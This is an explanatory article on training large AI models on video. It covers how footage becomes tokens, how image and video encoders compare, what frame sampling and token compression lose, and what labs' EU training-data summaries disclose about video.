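# Training Frontier Models on Video: What It Adds Beyond Text and What It Costs

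## How does training on video differ from training on text?

The large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude learned most of what they know from text, including web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Developers have since added still images, and several now add video. Some want a model that can answer questions about video, and others want one that can produce it. Some researchers also hope video will teach a model things about objects, motion and cause and effect that people seldom write down. Video is expensive to collect, prepare and process, so whether it is worth using depends on how much a model learns from it that it could not have learned from text.

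The issue is most pressing for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, but most of the controlled experiments use much smaller ones. Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A typical research model in this field has one or two billion parameters.

### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens. In text, a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. In video, it is a small patch of one or more frames. The network that processes the tokens is almost always a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between positions,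 and a second step reworks each vector separately. In a language model, attention mixes in information only from earlier positions, so the vector for the tenth word can draw on the first nine words but not on any later ones.

This makes it possible to train the model by next-token prediction. At every position the model gives a probability to each entry in its vocabulary, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The quantity to reduce, known as the loss, is

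$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half costs the model 0.69 at that position, and a probability of one in a hundred costs it 4.6. Training changes the parameters a little at a time so that the total falls. Nobody has to label anything, because the document itself supplies the right answer. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, to express how badly a model predicts text held back from training. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as unsure as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens.

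In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict a broad collection of data. Mid-training continues this process on new broad data. Instruction tuning comes later and is much shorter. In this stage, the model learns from examples of requests and good responses, so that it answers a question rather than adding more questions, as it might have otherwise.

A recent experiment at Meta went through all of these with a small model. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that Alibaba had pretrained on text. They mid-trained it on almost seven million 16-frame YouTube clips, without captions or any other text, and then instruction-tuned it on 3.9 million images paired with text. They gave the same instruction tuning to a copy that had not been trained on the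 video, so any difference between the two comes from the mid-training.

### Why video is a different kind of data

Text is made from a finite list of tokens, so a model can assign a probability to every token that could come next. Video has no such list. Two shots of the same white wall will differ in thousands of small numerical values, so it makes little sense to ask for the exact probability of one particular patch of a frame. Developers therefore have to either convert the patches into an artificial vocabulary or change what the model predicts.

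Video is also very repetitive. Cameras commonly record 24 or more frames a second, and in most footage each frame is nearly a copy of the one before. A model could score well on next-frame prediction by repeating the last frame, while learning almost nothing. To avoid this, researchers usually discard most of the frames. Hwang and colleagues kept one frame every five seconds. Tong, Fan and colleagues kept one per second in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), a larger study at Meta and New York University. But discarding frames can lose fast motion. A cup that slides off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a model trained at either rate gets at most one frame of the fall.

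Another difference is that writers choose what seems worth stating and leave out incidental details, such as the wallpaper in a room. A camera records whatever is in front of it, so the model has to work out which parts of the picture matter. This is a harder task, but footage also contains many ordinary facts that no writer would bother to mention.

Frames within a single video shot show events in the order they happened, while text can describe them in any order. A report can mention a fall before the slip that caused it, for example. Editing can break this order in video, so a training clip is usually one continuous shot.

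Most video is unlabelled. Raw video needs no labels for next-frame prediction, just as web text needs none for next-token prediction, but footage alone cannot teach a model that the object it shows is called a "ladder". That requires captions, which today are usually written by another model. Hwang and colleagues point out that such captions inherit the captioning model's errors and omissions. When they needed captions for a comparison, they used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for each token. It was many times larger than the model they were training.

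### Three uses of video, and the soundtrack

The most common use of video is to train a model to take in video and answer in text. A visual encoder, usually a separate network, turns the frames into vectors that the main model can process alongside words. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists video, text, audio, images and code among the material the model can handle. In training, developers typically pair sampled frames with a caption, or with a question and its answer, and calculate the loss on the words. Hwang and colleagues count Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's open family of vision-language models, among the systems that use video mainly in this way. With this loss, the model only has to extract what helps it predict the words. If the caption is "a man pours coffee", the loss doesn't reward the model for capturing how the liquid moves.

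Video generators reverse the roles. They take text as input and produce footage, and the loss applies to the frames. Gemini Omni Flash, for example, produces video with sound. According to Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, it learned from audio, video, images and text, with captions on the recordings at different levels of detail. A generator does have to learn how the coffee moves, or at least how that movement looks, but it doesn't have to be able to explain it.

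A single model can also learn to predict both text and video. Tong and colleagues trained a transformer to do this, with 2.3 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active for each token. Their training batches mixed plain text, raw video, captioned images, and video annotated with the action that led from one view to the next. The model learned to predict the next token in text and the contents of a video frame from the frames before it. They trained the transformer from scratch because a model built on a finished language model already has a great deal of knowledge, which makes it very difficult to tell what the visual data contributed. By default, however, the transformer received its frames through a visual encoder that other researchers had already trained and that stayed fixed throughout.

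A native multimodal model is trained on text and visual data together from the start. The more common practice is late fusion, in which developers attach a visual encoder to a finished language model and continue training. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that late fusion trains the two parts separately, on different data and with different objectives. Their own native models, trained at Tencent, learned from text and still images, not video. The experiment with Qwen3-1.7B falls between the two approaches, since that model predicted raw footage but began as a finished language model. Companies use the word "native" loosely. Google calls Gemini 3 Pro natively multimodal, but that doesn't establish whether it was trained to predict video frames.

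Most footage also has a soundtrack, and speech recognition software can turn its speech into text. An hour of lecturing yields a transcript of perhaps 9,000 words, from which a language model can learn exactly as it learns from a web page, without receiving any frames. Such transcripts may well be valuable, because people explain many things aloud that they never write up. But they contain little of what was on the screen, since speakers rarely describe what their viewers can already see. A report of training on video is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies whether the model received frames, audio or only transcripts.

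### What the laboratories disclose

European law has made this somewhat easier to check. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for these summaries. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Providers report the amount of video by choosing one of three size bands, the highest of which covers anything over one million hours, or about 114 years of continuous footage.

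OpenAI chose the highest band for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes publicly available audiovisual material, both instructional and of general interest, "represented in part through transcripts, captions, or metadata". A few lines later, it describes the same corpus as including "audiovisual content used through captions, transcripts, metadata, or related text representations", without the words "in part". The first wording implies that some of the footage reached the model as pictures, but the second leaves open the possibility that none did. OpenAI applies the disclosure to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, which presumably includes GPT-6.2. The document describes Astra as a text-output model with multimodal understanding but does not specify whether users can give it video.

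Google is more direct about whether it trains on video, though not about how. In 2025, it listed video in the pretraining data of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It does the same for Gemma 4, a family of open models with roughly 2 to 31 billion parameters, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The summary defines video as a sequence of image frames that may come with audio. The Gemma 4 models also accept video from users, which Google says they process as a sequence of frames. Google does not specify in the summary whether the models learned to predict frames or only to predict text about them.

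Less information is available about the newest Google family. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the model as one for complex coding and analysis. It does take video as input, if the software directory entry *Gemini 4 Neon* (TrustList, 2026) reports Google's developer pages correctly. xAI has placed Grok 4.5 in the top band for text, images, audio and video, according to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. Maynard also notes that the bands often group very different models together.

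Anthropic is the exception. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 marks video and audio as "Not applicable" and places text and images in the top bands. Anthropic's general notice on training data includes video in the online material its crawler collects. Both statements can be true, since a crawler may collect videos that never enter a training set. Some recordings may still have contributed to Opus 5 as text, because Anthropic says speech-to-text models produced part of its synthetic data. The news article *Behold Mythos!* lists text and images as Claude Fable 5's inputs and text as its only output. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces improvements in vision, which may refer only to still images.

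The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin collects and grades these summaries. Its index, *GPAI Training Transparency*, contains 80 of them, but none for Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 or Fable 5.2. AIAL gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 a C and a D+. Neither summary gives the model's size. When AIAL published *Enforcement day is here!*, no provider had indicated which specific websites it crawls, so outsiders could not work out, for example, how much of the footage came from YouTube. AIAL also lists models for which it considers a summary mandatory but could not find one. The list includes Google's Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni and OpenAI's Sora 2, which are video generators, the kind of model for which footage matters most.

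### The case for video and the case against it

Two arguments support training on video, and one is stronger than the other. The practical argument is that good text is running out. Hwang and colleagues note that training sets are growing faster than people write, and cite a projection that models will have used all public human text within about a decade. Repeating text helps less after a few passes, and video is the largest source of other data. Hwang and colleagues also cite evidence that repeated training on machine-written text makes a model worse. However, OpenAI generated part of Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Google did the same for Gemma 4 with its Gemini 3 models. The companies would probably not do this for leading products if the damage were unavoidable, so the shortage of human text may limit training less than the argument assumes.

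The other argument for training on video would hold even if text were unlimited. Tong and colleagues call text "a lossy compression of reality" and compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know objects only by their shadows. On this view, a model could read every description of a jug being poured and still not learn the geometry and physics of pouring. This is partly right, but video loses information too. A camera records surfaces from one angle and doesn't capture weight, force or temperature. Text is also often useful because it leaves out detail, as a map does. How much the missing detail matters depends on what people want the model to do. It probably matters a good deal for controlling a robot and much less for drafting a contract.

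The first argument against video is its low information density. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, a 16-frame clip takes up about 9,200 visual tokens and covers little more than a minute, in which a narrator would speak fewer than 200 words. The same number of text tokens would hold a long textbook chapter, and much of what such a chapter contains, such as a proof or a legal definition, cannot be filmed.

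Opus 5, which learned mostly from text, was released with no video in its training data. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and its twin Mythos 5.2 have solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Whatever data those models trained on, video is very unlikely to have taught them much about either subject. But Opus 5 also learned from more than a billion images, so its success shows what a model can learn from text and still images together, which makes still images as relevant a comparison for video as text is.

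Visual data also takes up computation that could have gone to language. Wu and colleagues estimated that, to predict text as well as a text-only model, their native models would need 4.7 percent more total computation with one visual token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9 percent more with three for every ten. These were mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and one of the larger ones used about 3 billion parameters per token. But the models trained on images did better on spatial reasoning problems posed entirely in words.

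## How is a video turned into tokens?

The software that creates a video file, called a codec, saves a complete picture only now and then and records most other frames as changes from their neighbours. A training program has to undo this compression, choose which parts of the footage to keep, and compress them again into vectors that a transformer can process. The model can't learn from any detail lost in these steps.

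### From file to token sequence

The program first decodes the file into full frames. A 720p frame is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, and each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. At one byte per number and 24 frames per second, one second of decoded video takes up about 66 MB. In an ordinary online video file, the same second takes up well under 1 MB, which gives an idea of how much of the footage is repetition.

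The program then samples frames, most simply at a fixed interval. For the 34.1-billion-parameter model in *Emu3.5* (2025), the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence sampled by scene instead. Software split each video into scenes, then took the middle frame of each short scene and frames at a regular interval from each longer one. This averaged one frame every 3.7 seconds, and the team found that it preserved the content better than sampling the whole video at a fixed interval.

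The next step is to resize the frames. Tong and colleagues shrank every frame to 224 by 224 pixels, about 5 percent of the pixels in a 720p frame. A person or a car is still easy to recognize at that size, but small print on a label is usually unreadable.

The program cuts the resized frame into square patches. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a frame 224 pixels square gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches, each made of 588 numbers. A patch can also span several frames. *SMaTE*, a paper on recognising facial expressions, describes how the video transformer ViViT can cut footage into these longer blocks, called "tubelets", so that a single token contains some movement.

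A visual encoder then turns the patches into vectors. Many encoders are transformers, so attention lets the vector for a patch showing a hand include information about the cup the hand is holding. Developers often merge neighbouring vectors afterwards. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models with 4 to 64 billion parameters for robots and vehicles. When these models answer questions about video, the encoder uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one. A 720p frame at full resolution would then take about 900 tokens instead of 3,600.

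The main model also needs to know where and when each token belongs. Cosmos 3 gives every video token coordinates for time, height and width. Counting frames makes a poor clock, since footage comes at different frame rates, so when the model generates video it scales the time coordinate. Each token covers four frames, and the coordinate advances from one token to the next by

$$\delta t = \frac{6}{r/4}$$

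where $r$ is the number of frames a second. The step is 1 at 24 frames a second and 0.4 at 60, so one second of footage spans 6 units in both cases. Such settings can have visible effects. When the video's coordinates started immediately after those of the text prompt, the first frames came out with oversaturated colours and checkerboard patterns, especially in the larger models. NVIDIA cured this by inserting a gap of 15,000 units.

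For video that the model only has to understand, Cosmos 3 also places written time stamps between the frames. *Apollo* (Zohar, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Meta and Stanford, tested this practice in controlled experiments with a model built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Time stamps raised the model's score on the study's own 400-question benchmark from 55.5 to 56.8 percent, a gain of about five questions. Separators without times raised it to 56.7 percent, so the benefit probably came from marking where each clip began.

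### One second of video in tokens

Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says 2.5 words a second. Google equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words, so a second of speech becomes 3 or 4 text tokens.

The number of tokens per second of video depends on the model and its settings. In June 2026, Google's *Understand and count tokens* put it at 263 for Gemini. Google's more recent token guide repeats that number but also gives about 100 as the default and about 300 at high resolution. Google's *Video understanding* explains these newer figures by stating that Gemini samples one frame a second, turns it into 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 otherwise, and adds 32 tokens for the sound and a few for metadata. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists a similar default of 70 tokens per frame, so about 100 tokens a second is the better current estimate for default use. These rates apply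 to videos that users submit, and Google may use others in training.

A model that generates video needs many more tokens, because it has to produce the movement between those sampled frames. Cosmos 3 makes these tokens with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses video into vectors called latents, which a second network can turn back into pixels. After a final merging step, each latent covers four frames and an area of 32 by 32 pixels. A 720p frame holds about 900 of these squares, and one second of video at 24 frames per second makes six groups of four frames, so each second becomes about 5,400 tokens.

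| One second of material | Size |
|---|---|
| Speech at 150 words a minute, as text | 3 to 4 tokens |
| Video in Gemini, default setting, with sound | about 100 tokens |
| Video in Gemini, high resolution, with sound | about 300 tokens |
| 720p video at 24 frames a second, Cosmos 3 latents | about 5,400 tokens |
| The same video as uncompressed pixels | about 66 million bytes |

A minute of footage at the Cosmos 3 rate takes 324,000 tokens, as many as a long novel. But each video token replaces 12,288 colour values, while a text token represents about four characters.

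### Four ways to represent a frame

Semantic encoders produce vectors that reflect what a picture shows. SigLIP 2, which Tong and colleagues use by default, was trained mainly to match images with text. Its vectors reliably distinguish a mug from a glass, or a person sitting from one standing, because captions mention such things. They capture the exact weave of a jacket or the shape of a shadow less reliably. Because SigLIP 2 is an image encoder, it processes each frame separately. Movement appears only as differences between the tokens of successive frames, and the main model has to infer it from them.

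A VAE's training, by contrast, penalises errors in the rebuilt picture, so its latents have to preserve texture, lighting and lettering even when a description of the picture would leave them out. This training does much less to place two different mugs close together in the VAE's vector space, so the main model has to learn that they are the same kind of object. A VAE for video, such as the one in Cosmos 3, also compresses across frames, so a single latent can hold a short movement.

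Both methods produce continuous vectors. A discrete codebook instead gives video a finite list of tokens, so a model can predict pictures the same way it predicts words. The tokenizer learns the codebook, which is a fixed set of vectors, then matches each part of the image to the closest entry and passes on only that entry's number. Emu3.5's codebook has 131,072 entries, which are combined with 151,854 text tokens in one vocabulary of 282,926.

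Each visual token in *Emu3.5* represents a square of 16 by 16 pixels, which takes 6,144 bits uncompressed. Rounding to one of 131,072 entries reduces that to 17 bits. To make better use of those bits, the developers enlarged the tokenizer to 455 million parameters and trained it partly to reproduce the features of a SigLIP encoder. The tokenizer needs a quarter of the tokens that the team's earlier model, Emu3, used for the same image. Even so, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 4,096 tokens, and the model can process 32,768 at once, so eight such pictures leave no room for text.

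Emu3.5 has an optional decoder that doubles the output resolution and improves faces and lettering. This decoder receives the same codes as the standard one, so the extra detail must come from what it learned about faces and letters in general. The result can look sharper without being closer to the original. Smooth motion also comes largely from a decoder. The main model produces widely spaced frames, and a separate video decoder, built from a 5-billion-parameter video generator, fills in the frames between them.

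The remaining option is to have no separate encoder and give the main model raw pixels. Each patch becomes a list of colour values, 588 of them for a 14-by-14 patch. No information is lost after resizing, and the model isn't limited by what another network fails to detect. But it has to learn everything about edges, surfaces and objects from its own training, which takes up some of its capacity.

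### Comparing the encoders

Developers long assumed that a model needs a semantic encoder to understand pictures and a VAE to produce them. Tong and colleagues tested this by giving otherwise similar 2.3-billion-parameter models different encoders. These included two VAEs, from the image generators Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, and three semantic encoders, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and WebSSL. Another model received raw pixels.

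The researchers produced pictures from semantic vectors with a representation autoencoder, which pairs an already trained semantic encoder with a decoder trained to turn the encoder's vectors back into pixels. They measured understanding on 16 benchmarks of questions about images, after some further training on such questions. They measured generation with DPGBench and GenEval, which test how well a picture matches its prompt.

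SigLIP 2 beat the FLUX.1 VAE on both. The semantic encoders as a group did better than the VAEs. This was true even of DINOv2 and WebSSL, which learned from images without captions, so the advantage can't come entirely from the text that SigLIP 2 learned from. On WISE, which tests whether generated pictures reflect facts about science and culture, models with semantic encoders scored three to four times as high as those with VAEs. The models with semantic encoders also kept improving as the researchers added capacity, while the VAE models levelled off. Models that used raw pixels did almost as well as those with semantic encoders on questions about images but produced weaker pictures. The choice of encoder made little difference to how well the models predicted text.

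The result undermines the assumption that generation requires a VAE, but it is weaker evidence about video than about images. All the benchmarks used still images, and the encoders processed frames one at a time at low resolution. The generation benchmarks test whether a model draws the right objects in the right arrangement, which a semantic encoder should do well. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that semantic encoders can still lag behind VAEs in reconstructing fine detail. This matters more for video, because small errors that change from frame to frame show up as flicker.

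Zohar and colleagues compared encoders on video, although their models only answered questions. The original SigLIP was the best single encoder overall, ahead of several trained on video. The video encoders won only on temporal perception, such as judging the speed and direction of movement. Combining SigLIP with a video encoder, InternVideo2, worked better than either alone and improved the benchmark score by about 7 percent. Image encoders are evidently good enough for most questions about video, but they lose information about motion, and a 3-billion-parameter language model didn't fully recover it from the separate frames.

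Cosmos 3 uses two encoders, a semantic encoder for video that the model has to understand and a VAE for video that it has to generate. The semantic encoder suits the two larger versions, with 16 and 64 billion parameters, because they started from Qwen3-VL, which already worked with semantic vectors. Switching to VAE latents would have lost much of what Qwen3-VL had learned. The VAE suits the generator because it came with a decoder for producing continuous footage, most often at 24 frames a second. Tong and colleagues' evidence comes from small still images, so it doesn't show that one encoder could do both jobs in Cosmos 3.

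Besides requiring an extra network, the division limits how information moves within the model. In Cosmos 3, the tokens for generation can draw on the tokens for understanding, but not the reverse. The part of the model that answers in words therefore cannot use whatever the latents record about how a liquid moves.

A single tokenizer can also learn to capture both meaning and detail. *AToken* (2026) presents one for images, video and three-dimensional objects. The tokenizer classifies 82.2 percent of photographs correctly on the standard ImageNet test and scores 40.2 percent on MSR-VTT, a test of matching videos with descriptions. Its rebuilt images are also statistically very close to the originals, with a distance score of 0.21, where zero is perfect. This suggests that the trade-off between meaning and detail comes partly from how developers train encoders and isn't a fixed property of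 compression.

### What frame sampling discards

The choice of encoder doesn't matter for frames the program has already discarded. At Hwang and colleagues' rate of one frame every five seconds, there is only an 8 percent chance of catching the cup in the air during its 0.4-second fall. Usually the model gets the cup on the table and then on the floor. It can learn that cups near an edge end up on the floor, which may be useful, but it has no example of falling. At one frame a second, the chance of catching the fall rises to 40 percent.

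One such frame is not enough to show movement. Measuring the cup's speed takes at least two frames during the fall, which even sampling guarantees only at five frames a second or more. Detecting its acceleration takes three, which requires 7.5 frames a second. Slow sampling can also make a moving person appear still. At one frame a second, someone who waves once a second may seem motionless because every frame shows the hand in the same position. Google warns users that fast action may lose detail at Gemini's default rate and lets them set a different one.

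Many early systems took the same number of frames from every video. This keeps the workload constant, but 64 frames works out to two per second for a 32-second clip and about one per minute for an hour-long film. Zohar and colleagues argue that this in effect changes the playback speed from one example to the next, which makes it hard for a model to learn how fast things move. They trained four models this way, with 8, 16, 32 and 64 frames per video, and all did worse than models trained at a constant number of frames per second. Switching to a constant rate at test time didn't close the gap, so the problem came from training.

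The rate itself mattered little. Performance depended more on the number of tokens per frame and per second, and 8 to 32 tokens per frame gave strong results at different rates, far fewer than the 256 patches in a 224-pixel frame. The researchers also tried 21 designs at four model sizes, and results at 4 billion parameters predicted those at 7 billion very well ($R^2$ = 0.938). The finding therefore probably extends to somewhat larger models, but frontier models have far more than 7 billion parameters.

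However, the finding depends on what the questions asked. Zohar and colleagues gave ten models the questions from existing video benchmarks, and the models could answer many of them from the middle frame alone or with no picture. For their own benchmark, they removed questions that more than half the models could answer this way. But a question such as "What did she do after closing the drawer?" can require several frames without requiring closely spaced ones. Low frame rates are therefore probably adequate for following events, but the experiment gives little reason to think they are enough for learning how objects move.

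### Merging and dropping tokens

Developers can also keep more frames and use fewer tokens for each. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes pruning, which permanently deletes tokens, from merging, which combines similar ones. Its most drastic example is LLaMA-VID, which reduces every frame to two tokens, one for the overall context and one for the visual content.

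How a model condenses its frames can greatly affect its performance. Zohar and colleagues compared three methods. Averaging neighbouring vectors after a convolution, a filter that slides across the image, scored 44.7 percent on a benchmark. Averaging after a simpler network, which processes each vector separately, scored 53.2. A Perceiver Resampler, in which a fixed set of learned vectors gathers information from the whole frame through attention, scored 55.5. On reasoning questions, however, the Resampler scored 55.4, while the simpler network scored 61.5.

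Those methods were part of the model during training, but most recent work compresses the tokens of a finished model without further training. *Beyond Pairwise Similarity* (2026) describes a typical merging method, which selects a limited number of representative tokens from each frame, assigns most of the others to the representative they resemble most, and averages each group. *Unified Spatiotemporal Token Compression for Video-LLMs at Ultra-Low Retention* (2026) combines merging with pruning. Its method keeps the tokens that seem most important and least redundant, merges the rest into clusters, and puts the merged tokens back among those it kept.

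Many video tokens are redundant. *InfoMerge* (2026) penalises tokens from unchanging parts of the picture that it has already selected, and a strong penalty works well, so repeating these parts evidently adds very little. Researchers now test severe reductions, such as keeping only 10 percent of visual tokens in *PURA* (2026). For a frame of 256 tokens, this would leave about 26, which is within the range that Zohar and colleagues found sufficient.

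Accuracy suffers when tokens look alike but mean different things. *PURA* notes that matching by similarity can treat tokens from separate events as redundant. If someone opens the same door three times, for instance, merging the three events would save many tokens but make it impossible to count the openings. Compression can also disturb the position information. *Query-Aware vs. Query-Agnostic Training-Free Video Token Pruning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lists methods designed to preserve the original coordinates when tokens are removed.

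Average benchmark scores may hide such losses. Researchers usually compare a model's score with compressed tokens to its score with all the tokens. In *Beyond Pairwise Similarity*, the uncompressed baseline, LLaVA-Video, averages 60.3 percent across the paper's benchmarks. A method could stay close to that figure while deleting most of the evidence of movement, because many questions in common video benchmarks need only one frame or none. A small drop in the average is good evidence that a model can still identify people, places and objects, but its ability to count repeated actions or judge speed would need separate tests.

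Selecting which tokens to keep also takes computation. *Video Codec-Guided Training-Free Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (2026) notes that choosing tokens within a frame often means measuring importance or distance over a large set of them, and this offsets some of the computation saved by shortening the sequence.

Some recent Gemini Flash models instead use what Google calls agentic processing, in which the model reads the transcript or loads selected frames as needed, and can raise the frame rate for important moments. Google reports up to 88 percent fewer tokens and about 7 percent higher quality on long videos. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* notes that these figures come from different tests. The benchmark with the largest token saving showed the smallest accuracy gain, and the one with the 7 percent gain showed the smallest saving.

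Agentic processing and the pruning methods that keep only tokens relevant to a user's request both depend on having a question to answer. There is no such question when pretraining on raw video, so a developer has to decide what to keep without knowing which details the model will later need. The savings reported for finished models therefore don't carry over directly to training.

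## What is the model asked to predict?

Sampling and encoding turn a clip into a sequence of tokens. The developer must then choose what the model should predict and how to score its predictions. Suppose a clip shows a white ball rolling straight at a post, and the ball is equally likely to bounce left or right. Both choices affect what the model can learn from the bounce.

### Words about the clip

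A vision-language model usually predicts text. If $v$ stands for the video tokens, $q$ for a question, where there is one, and $y$ for the caption or answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, v, q)$$

This is the ordinary language-model loss with video added to the context, so it rewards the model for detecting the direction of the bounce only if the caption mentions it.

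Captions often leave such things out. *InternVideo-Next* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues) notes that good video captions are hard to find on the web, so developers often generate them from a video's title and speech transcript. The paper also compares frozen encoders, whose parameters stay fixed while a small classifier is trained on their output. InternVideo2, trained on video paired with text, scored 86.0 percent on Kinetics-400, where objects and surroundings often reveal the action. It scored 65.9 percent on Something-Something v2, which depends more on movement, such as whether a hand pushes something left or right. V-JEPA 2, trained at Meta without text (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025, *V-JEPA 2*), scored 83.3 percent on the first test and 72.0 percent on the second. Both encoders have about 300 million parameters. They differ in more than their use of text, but text seems to help more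 with naming an action than with following a motion.

### The next visual token

With a discrete codebook, the loss has the same form as for words. If $c_i$ is the codebook entry at position $i$, it is

$$L_{\text{token}} = -\sum_{i} \log p(c_i \mid c_{<i})$$

This handles the bouncing ball well. For the patch to the left of the post, the model can give a probability of one half each to an entry that looks like a ball and an entry that looks like background. To generate a frame, the program picks one of the two at random and feeds it back to the model. Once the left patch contains the ball, the probability of a second ball on the right falls to almost zero.

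*Emu3* (2024) used this method in a model with 8 billion parameters. Given two seconds of footage at 24 frames a second, the model predicted the next two, and it could repeat the process to extend a clip by eight seconds. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), the advantage of such models is that one vocabulary and one objective serve many combinations of input and output. The survey also notes that errors accumulate in long outputs. In training, the model predicts each token from real earlier tokens, but in generation it predicts from tokens it produced itself, which may contain errors.

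The loss also doesn't account for how close a wrong answer is. If two codebook entries show nearly the same patch of grass, putting probability on the wrong one raises the loss as much as putting the same probability on a patch of sky. Some of the model's training therefore goes toward distinctions that a viewer wouldn't notice.

### Why squared error gives a blurred average

The possible values of a continuous vector can't be listed, so the network can't assign a probability to each one. In the simplest approach, the network outputs a single frame and the training program measures its distance from the real one, usually by squaring the error in each value.

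Take one pixel to the left of the post, and let white be 1 and black be −1. If the ball goes left the pixel turns white, and if it goes right the pixel stays black. For a prediction $g$, the average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-g)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1-g)^2 = 1 + g^2$$

Predicting white or black gives an average error of 2, while predicting 0, a middle grey, gives an error of 1. The same is true of the matching pixel on the right, so the frame that minimizes this loss shows two half-visible balls, which never happens in the footage.

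Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, explained the problem this way and found that absolute error only reduces it. Absolute error favours the median instead of the average. If the ball were equally likely to land in any of ten separate places, each pixel would be black at least nine times out of ten, so the median frame would have no ball.

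Mathieu and his co-authors tested a small convolutional network that predicted the next frame from the previous four, and scored it only on the moving parts. Trained with squared error, it scored 27.6 decibels (higher means closer to the real frame), worse than the 28.6 from repeating the last frame. The score rose to 31.5 when they added a penalty for errors at edges and a second network that learned to tell real frames from predicted ones. A frame that blends two possible outcomes, such as one with two faint balls, is easy to recognise as fake, so this adversarial training pushes the predictor towards a single outcome. They warned that adversarial training can be unstable.

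### The direction from noise to data

Flow matching, which Lipman and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced, keeps the squared error but changes what the network predicts. Tong and colleagues apply it to each frame as follows. The program takes the frame's latents $z_0$ and an equally large set of random numbers $\epsilon$, picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

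$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z_0$$

The model receives the mixture, the time and the preceding context, and predicts the direction that leads from the noise to the data. The loss compares this with the true direction:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, \text{context}) - (z_0 - \epsilon)\rVert^2\right]$$

To generate a frame, the program starts with pure noise and adjusts it slightly in the direction the model predicts. It then runs the model on the result to get a new direction, and repeats. Tong and colleagues use 25 steps.

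The best prediction under squared error is still an average. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that many paths from noise to data can pass through the same noisy point, and the ideal network outputs their average direction. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) writes this as $v_*(x,t) = \mathbb{E}(\dot{X}_t \mid X_t = x)$, the expected velocity given the current point and time. Averaging does not ruin the final output because the current point contains more and more information about the outcome as sampling proceeds.

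The pixel beside the post shows how. Suppose its noise starts at 0.30 and the network is perfect:

| Time $t$ | Value of the pixel | Probability of white, given that value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |

At first both outcomes are equally likely, so the average direction points towards grey and the pixel's value falls. By the halfway point, a positive value is already evidence for white, and the later steps move the pixel towards white. A pixel that started below zero would have ended up black. Across many runs, half the balls go left and half go right, and none of them is grey. If the program took only one step from $t = 0$, it would land exactly on 0, the blurred average.

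The method needs many passes through the network for each frame, and every value in the latents counts towards the loss, whether it describes the ball or the grass behind it. A sharp result also doesn't prove that the model has the probabilities right, because a generator that always sent the ball left would produce equally convincing frames.

### Features of the hidden parts

The fourth target is a set of features, the vectors that an encoder produces from the footage. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2, which has up to 1 billion parameters, to predict the features of hidden parts of a clip. The training program divides the clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, then removes most of them. An encoder $E_\theta$ processes the remaining blocks $x$. A smaller network, the predictor $P_\phi$, receives the encoder's output together with markers $\Delta_y$ for the missing positions,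 and predicts the features there. A second encoder produces the targets from the whole clip, $y$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y))\rVert_1$$

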